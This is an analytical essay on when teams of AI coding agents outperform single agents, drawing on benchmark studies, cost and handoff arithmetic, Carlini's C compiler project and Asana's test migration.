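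The budgets were upper limits, and some systems used more of them than others. With 1,000 tokens allowed on MuSiQue, the harder set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 260 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and about 530 as a sequential team. The team was still less accurate, which strengthens the case for the single agent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, scored 3 to 5 points higher on MuSiQue in a debate than alone at every budget of 500 tokens or more. The margins of error overlap, but these results don't support the idea that teams always stop being useful as models improve.

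Tran and Kiela then damaged the context to test their other prediction, using Qwen3 with 1,000 tokens. When they masked 70% of the words in the context or replaced them with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, the single agent stayed ahead, though by less than before. These results partly support the argument that fleets help by keeping each context clean. But a few irrelevant sentences are a much milder problem than hours of failed commands, so the experiment doesn't settle how a single agent fares late in a long session.

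### Tasks that need tools

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested agents on tasks where they have to act, read the result and adjust, which is closer to a software project than answering a question from memory. They ran 260 configurations on six tests, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their outputs are combined without being checked. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team has agents that all talk to each other, and a hybrid team has both.

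The differences between tasks were enormous. The percentages for the teams are changes relative to the single agent's score.

| Test | Kind of work | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
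| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but they did better on some tasks and worse on others. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent working through the same sources in order didn't search widely enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a wall looks up the recipe, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team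 assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting. Only the third had much to do, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

The bug-fixing result matters most to the dispute over coding agents, but it is weak evidence either way. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because running them is expensive. The hybrid team averaged 51.1%, close to the single agent's 52.2%. Each task is also a single bug in an existing program, which nobody would normally assign to a large group of agents.

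Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent scores above about 45% on a task. This fits the model of discussion above, in which groups that start out accurate have more to lose. But the 45% threshold is only a tendency. The regression behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in results it wasn't fitted to, and the table has exceptions on both sides. A decentralised team improved on the single agent's score on Workbench, even though that score was already 63%. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34%, but the best team added less than one percentage point.

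If the ceiling roughly holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for more and more of today's tasks, though buyers may then move to harder ones.

The study reports that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a centralised team, 5.1 for a hybrid one and 7.8 for a decentralised one. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts, rather than how often agents fail. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Error amplification also had no significant effect on performance once the regression controlled for other features of the teams.

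The order of the four kinds of team still makes sense, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final result. But Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most four agents, too few for a single checker to become a bottleneck, as Cursor's integrator did.

Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of iterations (turns of reasoning and acting), so each team member got fewer. They also describe total tokens as matched, but elsewhere report that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times the tokens of a single agent. Where teams lost, the extra tokens make the loss look worse. The 80.8% gain on financial analysis is harder to interpret, because some of it may come from the extra tokens.

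### Tokens, money and time

Whether a matched budget gives a fair comparison depends on which resource it counts. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, so reading messages from other agents didn't count towards a team's budget. Over a long project, the same rule would favour a single agent, which has to take a growing history into account at each step. Cursor's fleet read about 26 tokens for every one it wrote during the browser run, so whether reading counts could easily decide the result.

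Two systems that use the same number of tokens can also differ in price. Anthropic's subagents and many of Cursor's workers ran on cheaper models than the agents directing them. Comparing systems at equal total tokens would hide this saving, which is one of the better reasons to use a fleet. A fleet can also use tokens that a count of the workers' tokens alone would miss. The developer in *The Orchestrator's Tax* ran three coding tasks in parallel and finished in about 12 minutes instead of about 25. During the run, the orchestrator suggested checking on the agents, and the check brought tens of thousands of tokens of one agent's raw transcript into the orchestrator's own context.

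The clearest advantage of using many agents is speed. Anthropic's research system cut the time for complex queries by up to 90% by running subagents and their tools in parallel. A company that needs an answer today may be willing to pay four times as much for it. Comparing the two approaches at equal tokens leaves out this benefit, while comparing them at equal time leaves out the extra tokens used.

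The difference matters more on large projects. In 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean, a proof-checking program, verified it. Anthropic reports that this took a little under two weeks and about six billion output tokens. One agent writing at 950 tokens a second, the speed of Cognition's SWE-1.5, would need 73 days to write that much, even if it never paused to read. A single agent might need fewer tokens because it wouldn't have to coordinate with others, but it would have to use less than a fifth as many to finish as quickly.

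### Projects that don't fit in one window

Six billion tokens is 600,000 times the largest budget that Tran and Kiela tested. Their results are good evidence about answering a single question, but there is no obvious way to extrapolate from them to a project of that size. The argument that one agent has the full context also no longer applies there.

According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, the Fermat proof was too large and interconnected for any single agent. It cites early attempts that failed because agents lost track of the project's state and duplicated work. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which and lets agents search for results others have proved. But this compares agents with and without a shared record, so it mainly supports the third view, that the files matter more than the number of agents. One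 agent with access to Prove2Me might also have finished the proof, given enough time.

Anthropic's C compiler project would also be hard to compare fairly with a single agent. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions for $20,000. A single agent with the same budget would also have to work through a long series of context windows. Someone would have to decide whether it summarizes its context or starts afresh when a window fills, what notes it keeps, and whether a second agent may review its work. If this harness were poor, the single agent would lose because of the harness rather than because it worked alone. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, argue more generally that a test score reflects the model together with its harness and environment, not the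 model alone.

Voting doesn't work for such projects either, because five compilers have no majority answer. For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a baseline that uses one more model call to choose among or combine several independent attempts. With software, the experimenter could have five single agents each attempt the whole compiler for $4,000 and keep the version that passes the most tests. If the fleet's compiler passes no more tests than that version, coordination hasn't improved the result, though the fleet may have finished sooner.

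All three studies also relied mostly on prompting general-purpose models to work together. Models trained for teamwork, which Epoch AI expects, might share their private facts far more often than 6% of the time, so these results could underestimate how well teams of agents will do in the next few years.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

In a fair comparison on a project lasting several days, both sides would get the same models, tools, specification and starting code. The results would be graded on tests the agents can't see, and people who don't know which system wrote the code would judge whether they could maintain it. The single agent would get the best harness available, with compaction, written notes and a reviewer with a fresh context, since Cognition and Anthropic both found that a reviewer helps. If the fleet may use cheaper models as workers, the single agent should be allowed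 to delegate searches to them too, as long as only one agent writes.

The main budget should be set in money and cover the planner's tokens, failed attempts and any computing needed to run tests. Buyers care about money, and it accounts for cheap models and discounts for text the model has already processed. The experimenter would then repeat the comparison with a fixed deadline and report how much each side spent. Both comparisons should use several budgets, because the ranking may change as budgets grow, as it did between 100 and 1,000 thinking tokens. Human help also needs a limit, because if an engineer spends 20 hours sorting out conflicts between agents, that time is part of the fleet's cost.

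Each side would also need several runs, since a single bad decision on the first day can ruin a project. This would be expensive but feasible. At the prices of Cursor's SQLite experiment, ten runs would cost about $13,000 with a strong planner and cheap workers, or about $106,000 with GPT-5.5 throughout. The obvious next step would be to give single agents the same budget as the fleets and grade them on that experiment's hidden tests. But SQLite is unusually convenient to test because it has full documentation and a finished program to check against. A test on something like the billing migration would first need someone to list all the ways an invoice could be wrong.

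## Which work can be divided, and what handoffs cost

Long projects fail because small errors add up. Suppose a project has a hundred steps, an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The project succeeds 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the time. As with the billing migration, dividing the steps evenly among ten agents doesn't help unless someone checks each agent's work and has it redone if it's wrong.

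Let q be the chance that a block succeeds at the first attempt, c the share of failed blocks that the check catches, L the chance that a handoff loses something the next block needs, and m the number of blocks. If each block can be retried once, the chance that the whole project succeeds is

P = [q(1 + c(1 − q))]^m × (1 − L)^(m − 1)

For blocks of ten steps, q is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

| How the hundred steps are done | Chance of success |
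|---|---|
| One run or ten blocks, no checks | 37% |
| One run, perfect check at the end, one retry of everything | 60% |
| Ten blocks, perfect checks, one retry each | 91% |
| The same, with a 2% loss at each of nine handoffs | 76% |
| The same, with a 10% loss at each handoff | 35% |
| Ten blocks, checks that catch half the failures, no handoff loss | 58% |
| The same, with a 2% loss at each handoff | 49% |

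The whole gain comes from checking often. Retrying single blocks adds about 10% to the work, while retrying the entire project adds 63% and helps less. One agent would also reach 91% if it ran the same checks, saved its work after every good block and went back to the saved version when a block failed. It has no handoffs as long as the project fits in its context window. On a longer project it has to compact its context, which can lose information as a handoff can.

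Dividing work into more blocks helps only up to a point. With perfect checks and a 2% loss at each handoff, about six blocks is best, with a 78% success rate. A hundred one-step blocks would succeed only 13% of the time, because they would need 99 handoffs.

### What goes wrong between agents

Nobody has measured L for real projects, but one study shows where coordination fails. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,062 runs in which the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code could start subagents whenever they liked. Annotators found 804 coordination failures. Only 32 of these were briefings, interfaces or reports that left out or buried something another agent needed, so a better handoff note would not have prevented most of the failures. In 267 cases, agents overwrote each other's files or contaminated a shared workspace. In another 154,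 the main agent spread the work so widely that it used up the budget. The counts include only what annotators could recognise in a transcript, so they probably understate how often information was lost unnoticed.

How a project is divided also affects how much detail its handoffs lose and how many tokens they use. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a "telephone game" in which each handoff loses some detail. In one experiment, agents assigned to planning, implementation, testing and review used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic recommends dividing a project by the context each part needs instead of by the type of work. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already contains the reasons behind the code. Good divisions include researching the Asian and European markets separately and building two components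 with an agreed interface.

The guide makes an exception for a verifier that only has to run the finished product. The evaluator in Anthropic's application builder fits this exception, since it clicked through the program as a user would. The same system had a separate planner, so dividing by type of work can succeed when one agent gives the next a full written specification.

### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

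The hundred-step example assumes that every step is equally risky. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the same assumption for METR's early data. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If t is the human time and h the 50% horizon, then

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, works like a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The chance of finishing an hour of work is the same whether we count it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

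The model predicts that the horizon at 80% success is about a third of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about a quarter, which is close given the noise. High reliability looks much further off, since the 99% horizon would be only a seventieth of the 50% horizon. People did better on long tasks than the model predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies 6% success at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human data mixes people of different ability.

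Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the risk can change over time:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the risk is constant, and if it is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. These estimates convinced Ord, who had proposed the constant-hazard model. In February 2026 he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

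If the risk of failure falls during a task, dividing the task makes failure more likely, because each new agent starts again in the risky early phase. With κ at 0.6, a task that one agent completes half the time would succeed only 18% of the time if ten fresh agents each did a tenth of it without checks. But Hamilton's curve fitted the data no better than METR's did, as each was the better fit for seven models.

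Reading either curve this way can also mislead, because each combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the rest have a half-life of ten hours. The risk never changes within any task, but the failure rate among tasks still running falls from 28% in the first hour to 10% in the fifth, because mostly easy tasks survive that long. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't rule out a constant or even a rising risk within each task.

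Zhao also tested directly whether the length of a task affects its early steps. Qwen3-8B worked through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. It got all the steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but in only 573 when the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains.

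When Qwen3-8B was given the second half as a new task, with the correct value from step 24, its error rate fell back to the level of the short chain. Dividing the work can therefore help by itself, contrary to the simple arithmetic, because it makes each piece easier. But Zhao supplied the correct midpoint value, and a real project would need a check to make sure that value was right. Both models are also small and used no tools, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for the agents that companies use.

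### A million moves without an error

The most extreme case of dividing a task is the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of 20 disks takes at least 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Models that had to write out the whole solution usually solved stacks of five or six disks but failed on larger ones.

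*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each prompt contained the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new positions, which went into the next prompt.

To catch errors, the system asked for each move several times until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and the only rival is a single wrong answer, the vote is correct with probability

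P(correct move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If one answer in a thousand is wrong and there is no voting, the chance of finishing the puzzle is practically zero. Voting with k = 3 raises it to 99.9%. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle needs only a few more votes per move. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

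Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. The system therefore threw away answers longer than 750 tokens or badly formatted, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The puzzle has several properties that most projects lack. The next call needs only a short list of disk positions, so a correct handoff loses no information. Every step has one right answer under the given strategy, so votes can replace tests. Someone had also worked out the strategy and divided the task into moves beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how well models carry out instructions, not whether they can find a plan. They leave open the problem of how to discover a good division automatically.

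They also call the result a "multi-agent advantage", but the single agent in their comparison has to produce all the moves in one call. One program could instead ask a model for one move at a time, check each move by voting, and clear the context before the next. By Goldberg's test, the million "agents" are function calls because none of them keeps any private memory.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

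A C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions for a processor, is much closer to a real software project. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write one without internet access. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agents worked for two weeks over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000 in total, or about $10 each.

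Running day and night for 14 days, 16 agents would total 16 × 14 × 24 = 5,376 hours. The average session therefore lasted at most about 2.7 hours, though some may have been much longer. The average session read about a million tokens and wrote about 70,000. If each session counts as a new agent, the project had nearly 2,000 agents, with at most 16 running at a time.

The agents had no planner and couldn't send each other messages. A short script started a new session whenever the last one ended. To claim a task, an agent added a file with the task's name to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. Each agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and uploaded the result. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them on their own.

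Cursor's early fleet also had agents of equal rank, but they avoided the hard tasks and spent most of their time waiting for a shared lock. Carlini's agents had separate locks for separate tasks and, more importantly, very good tests. Hundreds of failing tests are in effect a list of tasks already divided. Each agent could pick a different test and run it to check whether its work had succeeded. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different existing program, such as SQLite, to compile.

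Carlini worked mostly on these tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Because the agents were short-lived, each one spent a lot of time working out the state of the project, and the arithmetic above leaves out that time. Carlini told the agents to keep instructions and progress notes up to date, and had the tests print only a few lines so that the output wouldn't fill the agents' context. Agents could also run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents, so together they covered more of the program.

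Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel and got stuck. The kernel either worked or it didn't, so they had only one task to work on. All 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini got the agents working in parallel again with the help of GCC, a widely used compiler that already worked. A new test compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, Claude's compiler had handled its files correctly. If it didn't, an agent could switch some of those files to GCC and try again until it found the one that caused the failure. Each agent had a different selection of files, so they found and fixed different bugs.

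Even this didn't separate the files completely. Some pairs of files worked when Claude's compiler handled either one but failed when it handled both, and the agents needed another method to find those pairs.

The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code. It could build a working Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, and it also compiled the video game Doom. But a good deal remained broken:

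- On x86 processors, Linux needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start. The compiler's version was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit is 32, so it called GCC for that part.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a program that can run, were unfinished and buggy. The demonstration used GCC's.
- It failed on some programs, and the code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's did with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

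Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, with limited success. New features and repairs often broke what already worked, so late in the project Carlini added automatic checks that stopped agents from submitting such changes. One agent's job was to merge duplicate code, because the others kept writing functions that already existed.

The kernel was originally a single task, so the compiler is evidence that good tests can make some work divisible. But it took an expert to think of the method, which relied on comparison with a working compiler, GCC. A new product usually has no such reference, though the billing migration does because the old system is still there. The company could calculate a random tenth of its invoices with the new system and the rest with the old one, then give each worker a different group of customers whose bills had changed.

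### Handoffs that a proof checker guarantees

Mathematical proof allows work to be divided more cleanly than tests do. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification. The model also writes invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. The software uses these to derive a list of smaller statements, and the program is correct if all of them are true. An automatic solver proves the statements it can. Separate agents work on the rest in parallel, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each result.

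Each agent needs only the statement it has to prove. If two agents both succeed, their proofs can't contradict each other, because the specification and the rules of logic determine in advance how the proofs fit together. If an agent decides its statement can't be proved, it can ask for a change to the program. The system then tries to reuse the finished proofs wherever the corresponding statements still hold.

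This made it possible to use a lot of computing on one attempt. With GPT-5 on a set of problems called Clever, it was worth continuing one attempt by the divided system for up to about 1,200 calls before starting a second, independent one. For a sequential agent, which kept revising its program after each error message, that point came after about 22 calls. The divided system could keep each proof it finished, while a sequential agent on the wrong track was often better off starting over.

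Although the divided system made good use of 1,200 calls, several independent attempts by sequential agents solved more problems with three of the four main models. On the Verina test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.1% of the problems with sequential agents and 66.7% with the divided system, even though the divided system could use up to twice as many turns. Only Gemini 3 Pro did better with the divided system, by about two percentage points.

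The harder sorting algorithms also needed human help. Gloeckle and colleagues split Heapsort into three routines by hand and wrote a specification for each. The system then proved all three correct, using 357 subagents in total. On Quicksort and Mergesort, split the same way, it proved two of the three routines and failed on the hardest. Dividing a problem doesn't help much if one part contains nearly all of the difficulty.

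### Why more agents can take longer

Even work that divides well usually has a part that doesn't. In the billing migration, the hundred workers need three hours each, or 300 hours in total. Suppose 30 of those hours go into deciding how the new tables will fit together and how to round amounts, and everyone else has to wait for these decisions. By Amdahl's law, the formula behind Cursor's lock bottleneck, a hundred agents speed up the project by a factor of

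1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) = 9.2

The job therefore takes about 33 hours, not three. A thousand agents would save less than three more hours, because the first 30 hours stay the same.

Amdahl's law gives the best case, since it ignores the time agents spend coordinating. Li and colleagues ran each of 354 coding tasks both with subagents allowed and with them switched off, using the same models and time limits. In 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and test, the average run took longer with subagents allowed. The agents also used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens. When both versions solved a task, the one with subagents was faster only 28% of the time.

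In one run, for example, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. The main agent sensibly spent the first 17.5 minutes writing the parts that all the commands would share. It then gave 22 commands to 20 subagents and waited for all of them, mistakenly assuming they had two hours. When time ran out, only two subagents had reported back, and five others had written code without reporting it. The main agent could therefore have started putting the program together much earlier, but it had neither combined nor tested the results, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

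Subagents helped more on larger projects. Li and colleagues compared the average share of tests passed with and without subagents on four sets of long tasks. Subagents lowered it by 8.3 percentage points on the set with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on LoopsBench, which had the largest. On LoopsBench, Claude Code fully solved six of 28 tasks with subagents and two without. On a set of small bug fixes, subagents lowered its success rate from 83% to 59%. The gains on LoopsBench come from few tasks and used many more tokens, so they don't show that subagents would outperform a single agent given the same number of tokens. They do fit the idea that a single agent runs into more trouble as a project outgrows its context.

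### Changes that work alone and fail together

The serial part of a project is often a set of design choices that several workers share. Coupling is the degree to which a choice in one part of a project constrains the right choice in another. It doesn't depend on whether two workers edit the same file. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example in which one worker speeds up a shop's software by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing function for changing a price delete the old copy. Meanwhile, another worker adds a function that changes many prices at once in the database. Each change is correct on its own, and Git combines them without reporting a conflict. But after the shop lowers a price from 100 to 80 using the new function, customers still see 100, because that function doesn't delete the copy in memory.

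How often code fails because an agent didn't know about another change depends heavily on which tasks are tested. Xia and colleagues built 36 tasks, each with two changes, one of which altered a function the other relied on. When an agent worked without knowing about the alteration, the combined code failed in 97% of runs. A short, accurate message about the finished change prevented 82% of these failures. On pairs of changes from the history of Django, a large web framework, only one of 834 runs failed in this way.

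The Django result partly reflects how Xia and colleagues chose the pairs, so it is less encouraging for fleets than it sounds. They used changes that people had already reviewed and accepted, and someone may have made them compatible before then. They also excluded pairs that Git couldn't combine, which made up about 36% of the candidates in one typical batch. Only 14% of that batch passed all the filters. The result is better read as evidence that changes which survive review in a well-organised project rarely interfere with each other, and that keeping them compatible takes work.

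*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with two on pairs of requests that were hard to combine. Some pairs were complementary, such as writing a function and writing the code that uses it, which won't work together if the function returns a list and the other code expects a dictionary. Others were "contradictory", meaning the obvious ways to carry them out conflict, although a careful programmer can satisfy both. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

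| | Complementary requests | Contradictory requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Two agents that took turns succeeded about half the time on both kinds, so seeing the other agent's finished code helped a lot when the requests collided. Telling parallel agents about each other didn't help significantly, and letting them message each other helped only a little. According to Mediratta and colleagues, the agents usually wrote about the right things but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, similarly reports that two cooperating agents completed 25% of its tasks, roughly half as many as one agent that built both features.

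The two studies deliberately chose requests that interact, and the parallel agents in the table had no planner that knew about both. The results therefore measure the harm from dividing a project in the wrong place. A good planner would give both requests to one worker or settle the shared interface before anyone starts. But it would first have to notice the connection, which is also the difficulty in Yan's Flappy Bird example. In the price example, nobody could have noticed the connection in the original code, because the copies didn't exist yet.

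### Plans that depend on what the agents find

A planner can't settle a choice in advance if nobody yet knows it exists. Suppose an agent converting one of the hundred billing tables will discover that the old system rounds taxes in an undocumented way that affects every other table. A fleet that converts all the tables at once finds this out within three hours but has to redo all hundred, which takes another 300 agent-hours. A single agent that works through the tables in order finds out halfway through, on average, and has to redo about fifty, which takes 150 hours. The fleet wastes twice as much computing but loses only three hours, because its agents redo the tables in parallel.

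If a project turns up only one surprise, a company in a hurry might still prefer many short-lived agents. The case for them is weaker when each discovery determines what to look for next. Engineers debugging a complex system often can't choose the second experiment until they have seen the result of the first, so extra agents have nothing useful to do. Li and colleagues found 40 cases in which an agent delegated an investigation that could only proceed one step at a time. Research that depends on earlier results must also be done in order, even if each experiment is easy to hand over.

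How much finished work remains usable after a change of plan also matters. WybeCoder can change its program halfway through because Lean can check which of the old proofs still hold. Tests are a less reliable check for ordinary software. In the billing example, every converted table could pass the tests the company wrote before it knew about the rounding rule, and someone would still have to work out which tables were wrong.

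## In what form buyers get long projects done

Most requests to a coding agent keep it busy for less than a minute. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. In early 2026 the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and it had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months.

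The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic thinks it fell partly because the user base doubled by mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The earlier rise was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

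The reasons Claude's turns end suggest that people often haven't finished deciding what they want. When Claude stopped on its own, the most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches. When people interrupted it, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 interactive sessions, and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. In ordinary use, then, a person keeps track of the overall goal and gives Claude a small part of the work at a time.

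Experienced users give Claude more autonomy but still monitor its work. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who have had 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Newer figures from companies look similar. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code logs from spring 2026. The median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th 94 minutes. Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, counts every turn as at least one minute, so its median is the lowest value possible. The 94 minutes include waiting time and come from different users, so they don't show that the longest turns have doubled since January. Jellyfish also credits Opus 4.7 with longer runs. That model's 99.9th percentile rose above 150 minutes at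 first, but by late April it had settled near 90, within the range of 70 to 100 that Opus 4.6 had already reached.

The longest 0.1% of turns made about 20 times as many commits as the shortest 90%, but they lasted at least 94 times as long as the median turn, so they probably made fewer commits per minute. Jellyfish still calls the long-running agents more productive. Some of the long turns were mostly waiting. One agent ran for more than three hours because an automated build hadn't finished, and another only ran a scheduled check every ten minutes.

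### What turn length leaves out

Turn length understates the work when a project uses delegated or restarted agents. If Claude starts ten subagents that work in parallel for half an hour each, the turn lasts about 30 minutes, but the agents do five hours of work. If a script builds one application in forty fresh 20-minute sessions, no turn lasts longer than 20 minutes, but the project takes over 13 hours. An always-on agent can monitor something for months in turns of a few minutes.

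Percentiles also weight every turn equally, however long it runs. If someone gives an agent a hundred one-minute jobs and one ten-hour job, the median turn is one minute, but the ten-hour job takes up 86% of the running time. A breakdown by running time or spending would be more useful than a median for finding out what buyers pay for.

The usage data also have gaps where fleets are most likely to appear. Anthropic left non-interactive use out of its study of sessions, though it says such use is a substantial share of activity. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session. A fleet like Cursor's, or the script that restarted Carlini's agents, would normally fall into one of these two groups. The data therefore show that long unattended turns are rare among people who work with Claude Code interactively,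 but not what share of long projects fleets carry out.

Evidence on how many agents people run at once consists mostly of anecdotes about extreme users. According to the podcast Chain of Thought, Anush Elangovan, who leads AI software at the chip company AMD, runs 10 to 12 Claude Code agents on three machines and uses 6.5 billion tokens a week. He lets them act without asking permission, and used them to rewrite a 25-year-old program for scheduling jobs on computing clusters in one night.

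### Four agents at Asana

Asana's *We migrated off Enzyme in 2 weeks* (2026) is one of the more detailed customer accounts of a long project. Asana wanted to move the tests for its web interface from Enzyme, a library that had lost its community support, to React Testing Library. Enzyme tests check a component's inner workings, while React Testing Library tests check what a user sees and does, so each test had to be rewritten rather than directly translated.

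Engineers ran up to four Codex agents at a time and gave each a `/goal` for one directory. They kept the computer awake so the agents could work overnight. OpenAI's *Asana cleared 5 years of engineering work in 2 weeks with Codex* (2026) adds that each agent had a separate copy of the code. The job took two calendar weeks and about a week and a half of engineering time. The models cost roughly $11,000 and the infrastructure another $1,000.

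There was no planner agent. Each agent's prompt included the goal for the whole codebase but assigned the agent one directory, and only the engineer who reviewed every change had to keep track of the whole project. The goal was unusually easy to check, because the migration was finished when no test used Enzyme. Since each agent worked day and night on its directory, the setup seems closer to a few long-running agents than to many short-lived ones, although Asana doesn't report how long each agent ran.

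Asana tried more elaborate setups, including tracked tickets, a notes file, subagents and longer instructions, but almost all of them did worse than its five-sentence prompt. Asana gives no measurements, but the failures are weak evidence against both elaborate fleets and elaborate files, at least on a job where the code already contains plenty of good examples to copy. Some of Asana's internal documents still recommended Enzyme, which misled the agents. Engineers had to step in most often because of slow and unreliable tools, such as an automatic style check that sometimes took more than ten minutes.

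The savings are less dramatic than the headline figures of five years and $6 million suggest. Gergely, who wrote about the project in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, asked Dan Ubilla, Asana's head of developer productivity, about these numbers. Asana had already migrated about a quarter of its 4,000 or more files, and the rest were low priority. The job would have taken five years if people had worked on it whenever they had time, rather than full-time. To get $6 million, Asana multiplied a generous estimate of the engineering time per file by the 3,000 or so files that remained, then added some time for cleanup. That comes to about $2,000 per file.

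Airbnb, which did the same kind of migration in 2025, had estimated that 3,500 files would take one engineer a year and a half. At that pace, and at the $300,000 a year that Gergely uses as the cost of an engineer, migrating Asana's remaining files by hand would have cost about $400,000. Asana actually spent $12,000 plus about $9,000 for engineering time, so it still saved about 95% by this rougher but more conservative comparison.

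### AMD's bug reports and Cognition's own code

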